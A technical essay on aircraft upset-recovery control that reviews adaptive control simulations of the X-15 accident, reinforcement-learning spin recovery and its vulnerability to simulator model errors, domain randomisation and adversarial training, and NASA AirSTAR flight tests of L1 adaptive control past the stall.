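The vector x contains the angles of attack and sideslip, the three rotation rates, and sums of past errors that help remove steady drift. A describes how the aircraft moves by itself, and B describes the effect of its control surfaces. Λ is the fraction of that effect that remains, 0.2 for the damaged surface. sat(δ) is the commanded deflection, capped at the surface's limit, and d is a constant disturbance.

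The controller also runs a reference model, which computes how an undamaged aircraft would move under the conventional gains. The correction is θᵀω, where ω contains x and a constant. Its adjustable numbers θ change according to

dθ/dt = −Γ ω e_uᵀ P B

Γ sets the speed of adaptation, P is a fixed matrix of weights, and e_u is the difference between the real aircraft and the reference model, minus the part that saturation causes. Without this subtraction, θ would keep growing in response to errors that a surface already at its limit cannot remove. A further term, left out here, keeps θ within a fixed bound. The stability proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that measures the errors and cannot keep growing.

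Without the fault, both controllers followed the mission closely, with altitude errors generally below 1% of peak altitude and speed errors below 3% of top speed. With the fault, the heading drifted to around 15 degrees under the MH-96, and the aircraft then left its path in a spinning dive. The new controller completed the mission about as accurately as it had without the fault, though the aircraft's control surfaces were at or near their limits for long periods.

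The MH-96 simulation resembles the accident, but other causes could have led to the same events. Dydek and colleagues present the fault as a sufficient condition that may have led to the crash. The simulated fault was a permanent loss on one surface, whereas the real disturbance lasted two minutes and 46 seconds. They had no recorded flight data and relied on the order of events in a published history. Their control inputs also leave out the thrusters, which Adams was using near the top of the climb. The simulated aircraft's wings did not rock excessively, and it never recovered from its spin. The team thinks the model probably became inaccurate soon after the dive began, when the real controller broke up the aircraft.

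The new controller kept the aircraft on its planned path, so the simulation never tested it in a spin or an inverted dive. The controller also differs from the MH-96 in several ways, including its extra measurements and its conventional gains, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adaptive law. The actuator description gives a maximum deflection of 30 degrees but no maximum speed, although the real surfaces were moving at their maximum speed in the final oscillation. The 2008 paper's conclusion that modern controllers would have brought all of the roughly 200 flights home safely goes well beyond this evidence. The simulation does make it plausible that a better controller could have prevented the spin if the fault was of this kind.

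Dydek's thesis contains a more direct test of the adaptive law, at 60,000 feet and Mach 2.6. The aircraft withstood a far greater loss of surface effectiveness with the adaptive correction than with the conventional gains alone. For a linear model, the proof covers any partial loss at any speed of adaptation, but the full nonlinear simulation became unstable when the loss was large enough. A time delay in the loop also made the controller oscillate faster and faster, so Dydek advises against high adaptation speeds.

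## Learned recovery from a spin in simulation

Major Adams had no spin recovery procedure for the X-15. Reinforcement learning can search for such a procedure, given a model of the aircraft's spin. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario* (Sayyed, Konar and Sinha, 2026) applies this approach to a simulated F-18 HARV, a modified fighter that NASA used for research at high angles of attack.

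### The simulated F-18 spin

The simulation starts with the aircraft in a flat spin, falling almost vertically with its nose not far below the horizon. Its angle of attack is 71 degrees, its speed is 63 metres per second, and it makes one turn about every four seconds. The policy receives the airspeed, flight angles and rotation rates, and moves the elevator, ailerons and rudder while the throttle stays fixed.

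The reward has two phases. While the aircraft is rotating at more than about 10 degrees per second, the policy receives

R₁ = −(p² + q² + r²) − 0.3 × (|pq| + |qr| + |pr|)

Here p, q and r are the roll, pitch and yaw rates in radians per second. The products are there because rotation about two axes at once produces a turning effect about the third, so a spin can spread from one axis to another. R₁ is about −2.9 per time step at the start of the spin and rises towards zero as the rotation stops.

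Below 10 degrees per second, the reward depends mainly on the angle of attack, which should settle at 17 degrees:

R₂ = −e² − 0.3 × e q − 0.05 × (p² + q² + r² + |pq| + |qr| + |pr|)

The error e is the difference from the target angle. The policy also earns 5 points per step for holding the angle of attack within about one degree of the target, and 3 points each for doing the same with sideslip and bank. It loses points for large deflections. A further term rewards progress towards the target at each step, which speeds up training without changing which policy is best.

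Sayyed and colleagues trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm that limits how far each update changes the policy. Training took 6,000 episodes of up to 200 simulated seconds each, about two weeks of simulated flight in total. In the test, the aircraft spun uncontrolled for 30 seconds before the policy took over at about 8,500 feet. The policy stopped the rotation and brought the angle of attack to its target, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet (1,200 metres) during the recovery.

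The control surfaces chattered, or moved rapidly back and forth. Sayyed and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which has no penalty for rapid changes of command. The simulator limits how far the surfaces can move, but they describe no limit on how fast. Real surfaces might not keep up with such commands, as happened on the X-15.

The paper also compares the policy with sliding-mode control, an established method that applies a strong correction to any error. It concludes that deep reinforcement learning can match any highly tuned traditional controller. The evidence for this is weak, because the text gives no recovery time or height loss for the sliding-mode controller.

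Sayyed and colleagues trained and tested the policy on the same aerodynamic model, and they describe no variation in its coefficients. According to the abstract, the policy also handles starting conditions absent from its training, but that would only test new states on the same aircraft. It would not show how the policy performs if the real elevator or rudder is weaker than the simulated one, or if the air behaves in a way the equations can't represent.

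*Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (Sayyed and Sinha, 2026) gives the equations for the same type of aircraft. At each angle of attack, the moments grow in proportion to the rotation rates and control-surface deflections, as in the S-2's table. NASA found that this kind of relation failed for an airliner's roll at an angle of attack of 40 degrees. A fighter may behave differently, but the spin test would not show whether it does.

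### When no control input is enough

A single unstable motion is enough to show why an error in control effect can be fatal. Let x be the aircraft's deviation, in degrees, from the angle of attack at which it balances, and let u be the elevator deflection:

dx/dt = a x + b u, with |u| at most U

The number a is positive and sets how fast the deviation grows by itself. The number b is the effect of the elevator, and U is the elevator's largest deflection.

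Suppose x is positive. The strongest possible correction is u = −U, which gives dx/dt = a x − b U. This is negative only if x is smaller than b U / a. In that case x starts to fall, the destabilising term a x falls with it, and the aircraft returns to balance. If x is larger than b U / a, then dx/dt is positive even at full deflection, and any other deflection makes it larger still. The same reasoning applies to negative x with the signs reversed. The recoverable set is therefore

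|x| < b U / a

Now take a = 1 per second, U = 20 degrees and a starting deviation of 15 degrees. The simulator has b = 1, so its limit is 20 degrees. The real elevator has half the effect, b = 0.5, so the aircraft's limit is 10 degrees. With L = b U / a and starting deviation x₀, the motion at full deflection is

x(t) = L − (L − x₀) × e^(at)

| Time (seconds) | Deviation in the simulator (degrees) | Deviation of the aircraft (degrees) |
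|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 11.8 | 18.2 |
| 1.0 | 6.4 | 23.6 |
| 1.39 | 0 | 30 |

The simulator predicts recovery after ln 4 = 1.39 seconds, but by then the real aircraft's deviation has doubled. A better controller would not help, because the values in the table are already for the best possible command.

The same error does little harm closer to balance. At a deviation of 5 degrees, a simple controller that commands u = −3x uses 15 degrees of elevator. The deviation shrinks whether b is 1 or 0.5, but more slowly with the weaker elevator. Flight tests near balance could therefore go well without revealing what happens at 15 degrees. Losing half of a control's effect is realistic past the stall, since the airliner rudder in NASA's tunnel had lost about two-thirds of its effect by 30 degrees.

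A real aircraft may end up in a spin or a steady deep stall instead of diverging forever, because the moments change with the angle. To stop a developed spin, the controls have to overcome the moments that keep returning the aircraft to its steady rotation, so recovery again depends on how much moment the controls can produce. Unlike in this one-variable example, a well-timed sequence of control movements can sometimes build up enough motion to escape when a steady deflection would fail. Reinforcement learning may be good at finding such sequences. It can help a controller recover from states closer to the edge of the recoverable set, but it can't make that set larger.

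### Training can favour unrecoverable states

A gust can push an aircraft to 15 degrees under any controller. A learned policy adds the risk that it will fly the aircraft there itself because its training rewarded doing so.

Suppose a policy loses one point per second until the aircraft is back in balance. In the simulator with b = 1, a gentle manoeuvre keeps the deviation below 8 degrees and takes four seconds, while a wide swing reaches 15 degrees but takes only 2.5 seconds. The swing scores better, so training favours it. On the aircraft with b = 0.5, the gentle manoeuvre can still work, but the swing ends in a loss of control.

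The F-18 reward allows this kind of manoeuvre. Its first phase penalises rotation, and its only term for angle of attack is the progress term, which doesn't affect the best policy. If an error in the table overstated the rudder's effectiveness at some extreme angle of attack, the policy could move to that angle to stop the rotation sooner.

A University of Bristol study, *Reinforcement Learning Derived High-Alpha Aerobatic Manoeuvres for Fixed Wing Operation* (2023), simulates a small aerobatic model aircraft that moves only in the vertical plane. The team tested the real airframe in a wind tunnel up to an angle of attack of about 20 degrees, then used other references to extend the aerodynamic curves to 180 degrees in both directions.

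One task was to go from level flight into a hover with the nose pointing straight up. To discourage climbing, the team gave more reward the lower the aircraft finished. They expected the policy to pitch up sharply. In some training runs it instead pitched down, swung through extreme negative angles of attack and came out pointing upwards, well below its starting height. This manoeuvre earned much more reward than pitching up, but the team questioned whether the model was accurate at such angles. The final policies did not complete the pitch-down manoeuvre successfully.

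For a task that required a steep descent within a short distance, the Bristol team foresaw that rewarding height loss would encourage a vertical dive, at speeds where the model was probably no longer valid. They therefore lowered the reward for gaining speed and ended the episode, with a penalty of 1,000 points, if the speed passed a set limit. This is a sensible way to keep training inside the modelled envelope if the engineers know where the model stops being valid.

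Some flaws in a learned policy are easy to spot in a simulator. Demir, Cilan and colleagues (2026), in *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a recovery system for the Hürjet, a jet trainer made by their employer, Turkish Aerospace. Once the pilot switches it on, the system uses the ailerons and elevator to return the aircraft to level flight. Early versions often produced negative g, which lifts the pilot out of the seat. The team then ended any training episode that went below −2 g. With this limit, the policy learned to recover from a steep climb by staying inverted until the flight path came down to the horizon, then rolling upright.

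Demir and colleagues plot two recoveries by a learned policy and a conventional controller. From a 45-degree climb with 100 degrees of bank, the policy levelled the wings in about six seconds and the flight path in about eight. The conventional controller levelled the wings in about eight seconds but never fully levelled the flight path. From a 60-degree climb with 30 degrees of bank, the policy levelled the wings in about eight seconds and the flight path in about ten. The conventional controller levelled the wings in about 12 seconds and again did not level the flight path. Some negative g remained in this second recovery.

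Company experts judged the policy better than the conventional controller, and their judgement is useful for assessing whether a recovery is quick and tolerable for the pilot. But they watched it on the company's own flight model, and Demir and colleagues report no flights and no tests with different aerodynamics. The experts could see negative g in the simulator and object to it, but if the simulated elevator were stronger than the real one, they would only see a better recovery. Both plotted cases start from steep climbs, so they provide little evidence about spins.

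### Randomised coefficients

The most common remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the coefficients randomly between training episodes. In the one-variable example, suppose b takes a random value between 0.6 and 1.4 in each episode. Recovery from 15 degrees requires b to be above 0.75, so it is possible in about 81% of episodes. The wide swing now sometimes fails, but training maximises the average reward and may still produce it. In Sayyed and colleagues' simulation, a successful episode could score about 30,000 points and a failed one lost 1,000. With those numbers, a manoeuvre that works 81% of the time averages about 24,000 points, so training would select it over a cautious manoeuvre that always works but scores 23,000.

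Engineers can raise the penalty for failure until the policy avoids the risk altogether. The policy would then stay below 12 degrees, the limit for the weakest elevator in the range. The aircraft with b = 0.5 could still be lost, because it lies outside that range and has a limit of 10 degrees.

Training can also take account of how much outcomes vary. Homola, Li and van Kampen (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, use an algorithm that estimates the whole range of future rewards for each action and can favour actions with more predictable results. They report better tracking with simulated faults and in flight conditions absent from training. In the example, this method could lead the policy to avoid the swing, which sometimes fails. But the algorithm estimates this variation only from simulated outcomes, so if b = 1 in every episode, the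 swing always works and its result looks entirely predictable.

Wada, Araujo-Estrada and Windsor (2022), in *Sim-to-real transfer for fixed-wing uncrewed aerial vehicle*, tested randomisation on real hardware. They cut a radio-controlled aircraft down to a half model and mounted it on the side wall of a wind tunnel at Bristol, free to rotate in pitch. A policy moved the elevator 20 times per second to follow a target pitch angle. In training, the target stayed within about 10 degrees of level.

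The team trained three kinds of policy, each in a different simulator. The first simulator used a simple linear model of the aircraft, the second added friction in the mounting shaft, and the third left out the friction but varied the aerodynamic coefficients at random. Each policy followed the target in its own simulator. In the wind tunnel, the policy trained on the plain linear model settled at the wrong angle at 10 metres per second and oscillated at 20, while the other two followed the target well.

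Wada and colleagues then altered the aircraft without retraining the policies. They added masses, doubled the elevator's area or deflected the aileron by 40 degrees. Only the policy trained with randomisation followed the target in every case. The table gives the estimated changes and the range used in training as multiples of the original values.

| Configuration | Pitch stability | Pitch damping | Elevator effect |
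|---|---|---|---|
| Range in training | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Added masses | 1.49 | 1.18 | 1.48 |
| Larger elevator | 1.28 | 0.98 | 1.41 |
| Deflected aileron | 1.25 | 0.96 | 1.15 |

Some of the changes went slightly beyond the training range. The randomised policy also coped with friction, which its simulator did not include. No choice of coefficients in the linear equation reproduces friction exactly, so it is an error in the form of the model. The policy's network had a memory of recent measurements and commands, and training on varied aircraft encouraged it to use that memory to find the elevator angle each one needed. The policy trained on the plain linear model moved the elevator almost identically in all four configurations.

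This is good evidence that randomisation can cover some errors of form, at least when their effect resembles the variations in training. It is less informative about departures, because the half model was stable in pitch and so tended to return to balance by itself. In the one-variable equation, the coefficient a is then negative and the limit b U / a disappears. All three alterations also made the elevator more effective, whereas an elevator usually becomes less effective past the stall. Wada and colleagues leave unstable aircraft to future work.

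### An adversary that changes the aerodynamics

Random variation may rarely produce the combination of errors that is worst for a policy. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) train a second network, the adversary, to look for this combination. The adversary changes the simulated aerodynamics during the flight and earns whatever reward the flying policy loses. The team holds each network fixed while the other learns.

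The adversary adds a number to each of the six total coefficients, three for forces and three for moments. Marquis and colleagues use flight data to limit how large these additions can be and how fast they can change. Because the additions apply to the totals rather than to terms in a particular formula, they can imitate a wrong coefficient, a missing term or a delay in the airflow, if the effect stays within the limits. In principle, this covers errors in the form of the equations better than randomising the coefficients of a fixed equation.

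The one-variable example shows how much depends on the size limit. Let the adversary add a disturbance d of at most D:

dx/dt = a x + b u + d

In the worst case, d pushes against the correction, and the guaranteed recoverable set shrinks to |x| < (b U − D) / a. At full deflection, an elevator with half the assumed effect provides 10 degrees per second less correction than assumed, so the simulator needs D = 10 to represent it. The limit is then 10 degrees, as on the real aircraft. Data from normal flight can't show how large the errors are past the stall. If D were set to 3 based on that data, the limit would be 17 degrees, and the swing to 15 would still look safe.

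Marquis and colleagues tested the method on a simulated 4.9-kilogram aircraft flying looped paths in wind. They trained four policies for each setting and evaluated each in 1,000 trials, against an adversary trained on a different controller. After 500 rounds of training, the policies trained against an adversary had an average path error of 4.21 metres, compared with 4.94 metres for those trained with random disturbances. Their average maximum error was 6.46 metres, compared with 8.81 metres. After only 100 rounds, however, the policies trained against an adversary performed worst, probably because they had not yet converged.

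A policy trained for 1,000 rounds also beat a conventional model-based controller, with an average path error of 2.77 metres against an adversary, compared with 5.96 metres. The improvement seems real for this task, though Marquis and colleagues caution that it depends on their set-up and tuning. The task was ordinary path-following, with no stalls or spins, and they have not yet flown the policy.

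### Sliding-mode feedback around a learned policy

In their later paper, Sayyed and Sinha keep the learned policy but add a sliding-mode controller to correct it. For each of angle of attack, sideslip and bank, the controller combines the error e with its rate of change and its accumulated sum:

s = de/dt + λ₁ e + λ₂ ∫ e dt

The gains λ₁ and λ₂ are positive constants, chosen so that the error dies away once s is zero. The controller therefore drives s towards zero:

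u_SMC = g⁻¹ × (u_r − (K √|s| + ε) × sign(s))

The term u_r cancels the known part of the motion, K and ε set the strength of the correction, and sign(s) makes the correction oppose the error. The factor g is the effect of the control surfaces according to the model, the equivalent of b in the one-variable example. The full command is

u = u_RL + ζ u_SMC

where u_RL comes from the learned policy. The switch ζ is 0 while all three errors stay within about three degrees, so the policy flies alone. When an error grows larger, ζ becomes 1 and the feedback joins in. A separate filter limits the policy's deflections and their speed, which is a simpler check than the barrier functions used in some other safety filters.

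The stability proof requires

ζ ε > δ_max + d_max

Here δ_max bounds the effect of the policy's errors and d_max bounds outside disturbances and errors in the model. The proof doesn't depend on the form of those errors. It covers a delay in the airflow as well as a wrong coefficient, as long as the delay's effect stays below the bound and acts on the motion in the same way as the control surfaces do.

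The guarantee is weaker than this suggests. Its condition can't hold when ζ is 0, because the left side is then also 0. While the policy flies alone, Sayyed and Sinha rely on their observation that the errors stayed small in simulation. The controller also divides by g, so it needs the table's value for control effect. If that value had the wrong sign, the correction would push the wrong way.

The most serious gap is that the proof assumes the surfaces deliver the whole command, although the paper claims stability under actuator limits. At a deviation of 15 degrees, the aircraft with b = 0.5 needs more than 30 degrees of elevator to begin recovering, but only 20 are available. Increasing ε raises the command, but a saturated elevator cannot deflect any further. The feedback can override a policy that commands too little or pushes the wrong way, which is valuable near the edge of the recoverable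 set, but outside that set no controller can recover the aircraft.

Sayyed and Sinha trained the policy with random changes to mass, aerodynamic coefficients and wind. In their spin simulation, the policy alone reached the target angle of attack soonest, and the controller combining it with sliding-mode control reached it shortly after. Sliding-mode control alone took roughly 8 to 10 seconds longer. The combined controller chattered much less than the policy alone, and it also reduced the overshoot and oscillation of a partly trained policy. The spin results come from a single training run, so they don't show how much the outcome varies between runs.

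The team also ran 1,000 trials from random starting conditions, and in most of them the final angle of attack was within half a degree of the target. The paper acknowledges that these trials varied the starting state but not the aircraft. The starting conditions were also milder than the spin in the earlier study, with an angle of attack of at most 60 degrees and a yaw rate of at most 30 degrees per second, compared with 71 degrees and about 84 degrees per second in the spin.

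### Learned policies on real aircraft

Among these studies, a series of perched landings at Bristol comes closest to post-stall flight on real hardware. In these landings, a small aircraft with movable wing sweep imitates a bird landing on a perch. Fletcher, in *Application of Reinforcement Learning to the Flight Control* (2025), trained policies for this landing in simulation and tested them in flight. Policies trained with simulated atmospheric disturbances ended closer to the intended final state. Fletcher also improved the numerical model and describes much of the work as an effort to overcome an incomplete or inaccurate simulator.

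*Reinforcement Learning Derived High-Alpha Aerobatic Manoeuvres for Fixed Wing Operation* reports that, in earlier flights from the same line of work, policies that beat the baseline in simulation generally also beat it in flight, but a significant gap between simulation and reality remained even after randomisation. A simulator can therefore be useful for choosing between policies before it is accurate enough to predict how well any of them will fly. This is more reassuring for landing, where an inaccurate policy mostly means a larger landing error, than for spin recovery, where the best policy in the simulator may still rely on the controls having an effect that they don't have on the real aircraft.

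Fletcher's thesis also proposes a system that would learn aerobatic manoeuvres entirely from real flights. This would remove the simulator's errors from training, but the aircraft would have to survive the system's early mistakes. So far, Fletcher has demonstrated the idea only in simulation.

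## NASA's AirSTAR tests of model-based control past the stall

In 2010 and 2011, NASA flew a scale-model airliner past the stall with a controller that engineers had designed mainly for one condition in ordinary flight. The aircraft was part of AirSTAR (Airborne Subscale Transport Aircraft Research), and NASA had already tested the same aircraft design at the same scale in its wind tunnels. The controller's simple model was certain to be wrong past the stall, but the controller measured the effect of the error and corrected for it many times a second.

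Several methods correct a wrong model this way. They differ in how much of the model they keep, and so in which errors can still cause trouble.

### Dynamic inversion

Dynamic inversion relies heavily on the model. Suppose the rate q at which the nose rotates changes according to

dq/dt = f + g δ

Here f is the pitch acceleration with the elevator neutral, g is the extra acceleration per degree of elevator, and δ is the elevator deflection. Both f and g vary with angle of attack. The controller first chooses the acceleration it should produce, ν, usually from the difference between the commanded and measured pitch rates. It then solves the equation for δ. The real f and g are unknown, so it uses the model's values, f̂ and ĝ:

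δ = (ν − f̂) / ĝ

On the real aircraft, this deflection gives

dq/dt = (g/ĝ) ν + f − (g/ĝ) f̂

If the model is right, f cancels and the acceleration equals ν. The aircraft then responds the same way at every angle of attack, however irregular its aerodynamics.

If only f̂ is wrong, the acceleration is ν + (f − f̂), so the full error is added to the acceleration. On the S-2, an error of 0.01 in the pitching-moment coefficient changed the pitch acceleration by about 10 degrees per second squared. If ν is five times the pitch-rate error, the aircraft then settles at a pitch rate 2 degrees per second away from the command. If f̂ is correct but the real elevator has half its modeled effect, the acceleration is (ν + f)/2. The aircraft then responds half as strongly to ν, and half of f is left uncancelled.

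Feedback can remove a steady error by adding up the error over time and adjusting the command until the error disappears. This is harder near the stall, where the model's error, f − f̂, changes quickly with angle of attack. If the real aircraft tends to pitch up where the model predicts it will pitch down, the controller cancels a stabilising moment that doesn't exist. Feedback corrects this slightly late, which can start an oscillation.

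### Dynamic inversion on a T-tail airliner

*Design and Flight Testing of a Feedback-Linearising Control Law*, by Pusztai, Lowenberg and Neild, describes flights in which this seems to have happened. Feedback linearisation is another name for dynamic inversion. The University of Bristol team built 3.7% scale models of NASA's generic T-tail airliner and measured their aerodynamics in a wind tunnel at angles of attack up to 60 degrees. They fitted polynomials to the data, and the flight computer used these to calculate the cancelling commands 50 times per second. The results, presented in 2024, cover stalls at angles of attack up to 30 degrees.

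The controller cancelled only part of the aerodynamics. Above 15 degrees angle of attack, the aircraft no longer tends to turn its nose into the oncoming air. The rudder could in principle correct this, but it loses almost all its effect between 20 and 30 degrees, so trying would only have driven it to its limit. The team did not cancel this instability and relied on other stabilising effects instead.

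Dynamic inversion worked well in roll and yaw. The team compared it with direct control by the pilot's stick and with a simple fixed-gain damper. In stalls during hard manoeuvres, dynamic inversion held bank and sideslip tightly, while the other two let the nose swing away. In slow, level stalls, both automatic controllers suppressed the violent wing rocking that occurred under direct control. All three flights still ended in a steady deep stall after about five seconds, where dynamic inversion's high gains eventually saturated the ailerons and rudder.

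Pitch was harder to control. In one flight, the pilot slowed the aircraft with the stick fully back, and the controller was supposed to hold the angle of attack at 10 degrees. Instead, the angle oscillated until the pilot began to recover. Other flights had suggested that the wind-tunnel curve for pitching moment was wrong near the stall, so Pusztai and colleagues simulated the flight with the original curve and with a corrected one. The controller performed well with the original curve, but with the corrected curve the oscillations grew much as they had in flight.

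This is good evidence that a model error caused the problem, but it doesn't show which one. The correction made three changes at once: it moved the onset of the pitch-up to a lower angle, changed the slope of the curve and added hysteresis.

The roll controller tolerated model errors better than the pitch controller did. Some of its data came from a wing without extended flaps, although the aircraft flew with them extended, and the team noticed no serious loss of performance. One likely reason is that the roll controller mainly used the model to adjust its gains, so an error made the response somewhat too strong or too weak. The pitch controller, by contrast, had to cancel a moment that changes direction near the stall.

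### Measured acceleration in place of the model

The incremental version of dynamic inversion avoids most of this dependence by measuring the acceleration. Let a₀ be the measured pitch acceleration and δ₀ the present elevator deflection, so that a₀ = f + g δ₀. A few milliseconds later, f has hardly changed. A new deflection δ therefore gives an acceleration of about

a = a₀ + g (δ − δ₀)

To obtain the acceleration ν, the controller commands

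δ = δ₀ + (ν − a₀) / ĝ

The model's f̂ has disappeared. The measured acceleration already includes the pitch-up, the hysteresis and anything else the air is doing, so nobody has to put these effects in a table. The controller still needs the control effectiveness ĝ. If it is wrong, the error after one step is

a − ν = (1 − g/ĝ) × (a₀ − ν)

If the elevator has half the assumed effect, the error halves at each step and, at 200 steps per second, would fall to about a thousandth of its initial size in 50 milliseconds. If the elevator has two and a half times the assumed effect, the error grows by half at each step and changes direction each time. The error also grows if the assumed effect, ĝ, has the wrong sign. In this idealised case, the method works as long as the real effect has the same sign as the assumed effect and is less than twice as large.

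Real aircraft allow less error than this. The elevator takes time to move, and engineers usually have to calculate angular acceleration from noisy measurements of the rotation rate. Filtering out the noise adds a delay, but the method needs acceleration and deflection measurements from the same moment. When the elevator has almost no effect, the method keeps adding deflection until the elevator reaches its limit.

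### L1 adaptive control

L1 adaptive control, the method on AirSTAR, uses a model of how the aircraft should respond and estimates everything that differs from it. Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues (2011), in *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*, describe a simple version that they fitted to a small drone. The drone had to follow a commanded turn rate, r. The measured turn rate is y, the command sent to the autopilot is u, and the motion is

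dy/dt = −m y + m (u + σ)

Without σ, this is the desired response, a smooth approach to the commanded rate at a speed set by m. The signal σ stands for whatever makes the equation true of the real drone, including wrong coefficients, gusts and missing effects. The controller then repeats three steps:

1. A predictor calculates the turn rate ŷ from the same equation, using an estimate σ̂: dŷ/dt = −m ŷ + m (u + σ̂).
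2. The controller compares the prediction with the measurement and corrects the estimate: dσ̂/dt = −Γ (ŷ − y). It also keeps σ̂ within fixed bounds.
3. A low-pass filter C removes the fast changes from the estimate, and the controller subtracts what remains from the command: u = r − C σ̂.

For example, if the drone turns more slowly than predicted, the estimate σ̂ falls and the command rises. The adaptation gain Γ was 30,000, so the estimate changed very quickly. The filter mainly passed changes slower than about one cycle every ten seconds.

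L1 control differs from older adaptive controllers mainly in its filter. In Dydek's X-15 simulations, a time delay made an adaptive controller oscillate, and she advised against fast adaptation. Xargay, Hovakimyan and colleagues argue in *L1 Adaptive Flight Control System* that L1 control removes the conflict between fast adaptation and tolerance of time delays. The controller can update its estimate as fast as the computer allows, because the filter limits how much of the estimate reaches the control surfaces. Engineers can choose the filter with standard methods for linear systems.

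The stability proof requires

‖H (1 − C)‖ × L < 1

L is the most that the unknown disturbance can change per unit change in y. The term 1 − C represents the part of the disturbance that the filter leaves uncorrected, and H describes how that part affects the response. The double bars denote the L1 norm, which is the largest factor by which a system can magnify the peak of its input. The method is named after this norm. Roughly, the condition prevents the uncorrected part from feeding back on itself and growing.

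H depends on the real aircraft, so checking the condition still requires some knowledge of that aircraft. Using their nominal model of the drone, Dobrokhodov and colleagues found that the condition held up to L = 0.9. An abrupt pitch-up near the stall corresponds to a large L. A faster filter can compensate by correcting more of the disturbance, but it also lets through faster commands, which are the most sensitive to delay.

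### Whether L1 control adapts

Critics have questioned whether L1 control is adaptive at all, and the equations for the drone give them some support. Suppose the estimate is perfect, so that σ̂ = σ, and the filter is of the simplest kind, with bandwidth ω. The three steps then combine into

u = r − (ω/m) y + ω ∫ (r − y) dt

This is a fixed-gain proportional-integral controller, one of the oldest and most widely used kinds. This version of L1 control gets closer to that controller as the estimate gets faster, at least until σ̂ reaches its bounds. A well-chosen fixed controller might therefore do equally well with less computation.

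The method's proponents can reply that this makes it predictable. Their central theorem is that an L1 controller stays close to a nonadaptive reference controller that is given the exact disturbance. Dobrokhodov and colleagues count unpredictability among the main faults of earlier adaptive controllers, and they demonstrated it on their drone's hardware in a ground simulation. They added dynamics that the controllers had not been designed for, then commanded a turn rate that oscillated at increasing frequency. An older type of adaptive controller briefly lost stability at 1 radian per second and became unstable at 1.6. A modified version stayed stable but followed even slow commands poorly. L1 control also stayed stable, and it lost accuracy only as the command frequency rose above its filter's bandwidth.

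These tests support L1 control over older adaptive controllers, but they don't include the fixed controller that the objection is about. A piloted AirSTAR simulation by Xargay and colleagues compared L1 control with a similar controller, the simulated aircraft's own fixed controller, which was also proportional-integral. The two performed about equally well on the normal aircraft. When the team removed the aircraft's natural pitch stability, it became prone to oscillations and nearly uncontrollable under the fixed controller, but oscillated only somewhat under L1 control. The fixed controller might have done better with different tuning, so the simulation can't show that adaptation made the difference.

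### Landing with reduced stability

The AirSTAR aircraft was a 5.5% scale model of a twin-engined airliner, with a wingspan of 2 metres and a take-off weight of about 24 kilograms. A safety pilot used a hobbyist's radio transmitter to take the model off and land it. In between, a research pilot flew it from a cockpit on the ground, and the experimental controllers ran on a ground computer linked to the aircraft by radio. The model rotated 4.26 times as fast as a full-size airliner would, so the pilot and the controller had less time to react.

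In *Flight Test of L1 Adaptive Control Law*, Gregory, Xargay and colleagues report on flights in September 2010 and May 2011. They designed the controller at one flight condition, an airspeed of 80 knots at 1,000 feet with an angle of attack of about 4.5 degrees. The controller followed the pilot's commands for angle of attack, roll rate and sideslip, and updated its estimates 600 times per second.

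One task was to land on a simulated runway shown on the pilot's display. The pilot started 90 feet to one side, 1,800 feet away and 100 feet up, and had to make a series of S-turns to line up with the runway. To make the task harder, researchers had the inner elevator segments move with the measured angle of attack to counteract the aircraft's natural pitch stability, and they reduced its roll damping to match. A 100% reduction in stability left the aircraft neutrally stable, and a 125% reduction made it unstable. The pilot also lost half of the pitch control because the inner segments were no longer available.

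The pilot rated each landing on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 means that the pilot hardly has to compensate for the aircraft's behaviour, 7 to 9 mean that performance is no longer adequate, and 10 means loss of control. Boeing tested a fixed controller with and without an adaptive correction, using the same aircraft and task (Gregory, Gadient and Lavretsky, *Flight Test of Composite Model Reference Adaptive Control (CMRAC) Augmentation*).

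| Controller | Normal stability | Neutral stability | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct stick control | 4 | 10 | No rating given |
| L1 adaptive | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Boeing, fixed | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Boeing, fixed with adaptive correction | 4 | 4 | 7 |

The pilot expected a catastrophic landing if he flew the neutrally stable aircraft under direct control. With L1 control, he landed safely even when the aircraft was unstable, though not with adequate precision. Each rating seems to come from a single landing, so a one-point difference means little.

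The two Boeing controllers give the most direct evidence on whether adaptation helps, because both use the same fixed controller. The adaptive correction improved the rating by three points at neutral stability and by two on the unstable aircraft. Turbulence varied between the flights, but the pilot said it made no difference to the fixed controller's rating of 9.

Adaptation did less well in Boeing's tests at altitude. With the aircraft at neutral stability, the crew had to stop the test under both controllers because of roll oscillations. These were worse with the adaptive correction, but that flight also had more turbulence. The fixed controller tolerated 70 milliseconds of added delay, and the adaptive one tolerated 65. When the unstable aircraft was landing, some of the adaptive gains stayed at their upper bound, and Gregory and colleagues suggest the correction may have been too strong.

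### Changes for flight past the stall

After the June 2010 flights, NASA wanted to use L1 control to hold the aircraft steady past the stall while engineers measured its aerodynamics. The team switched to measuring roll and yaw rates relative to the oncoming air instead of the fuselage, added roll damping between 11 and 17 degrees angle of attack, and widened the angle-of-attack filter.

The third change improved tracking around and just past the stall, but it reduced the total delay that the controller could tolerate from 146 to 116 milliseconds. A wider filter lets the controller make faster corrections. A fixed delay takes up more of a faster correction's cycle, so the correction is further out of step with the motion it should oppose. All else equal, corrections about 26% faster would account for the whole loss. The aircraft's normal delay was 21 milliseconds, well below the new limit.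 On a full-size airliner, where motions are 4.26 times slower, that limit would correspond to about half a second.

The team had expected this trade-off from the theory. It is consistent with their claim that fast estimation need not reduce robustness, because they changed the filter and not the estimate. But L1 control, like other feedback control, still trades accuracy against tolerance of delay.

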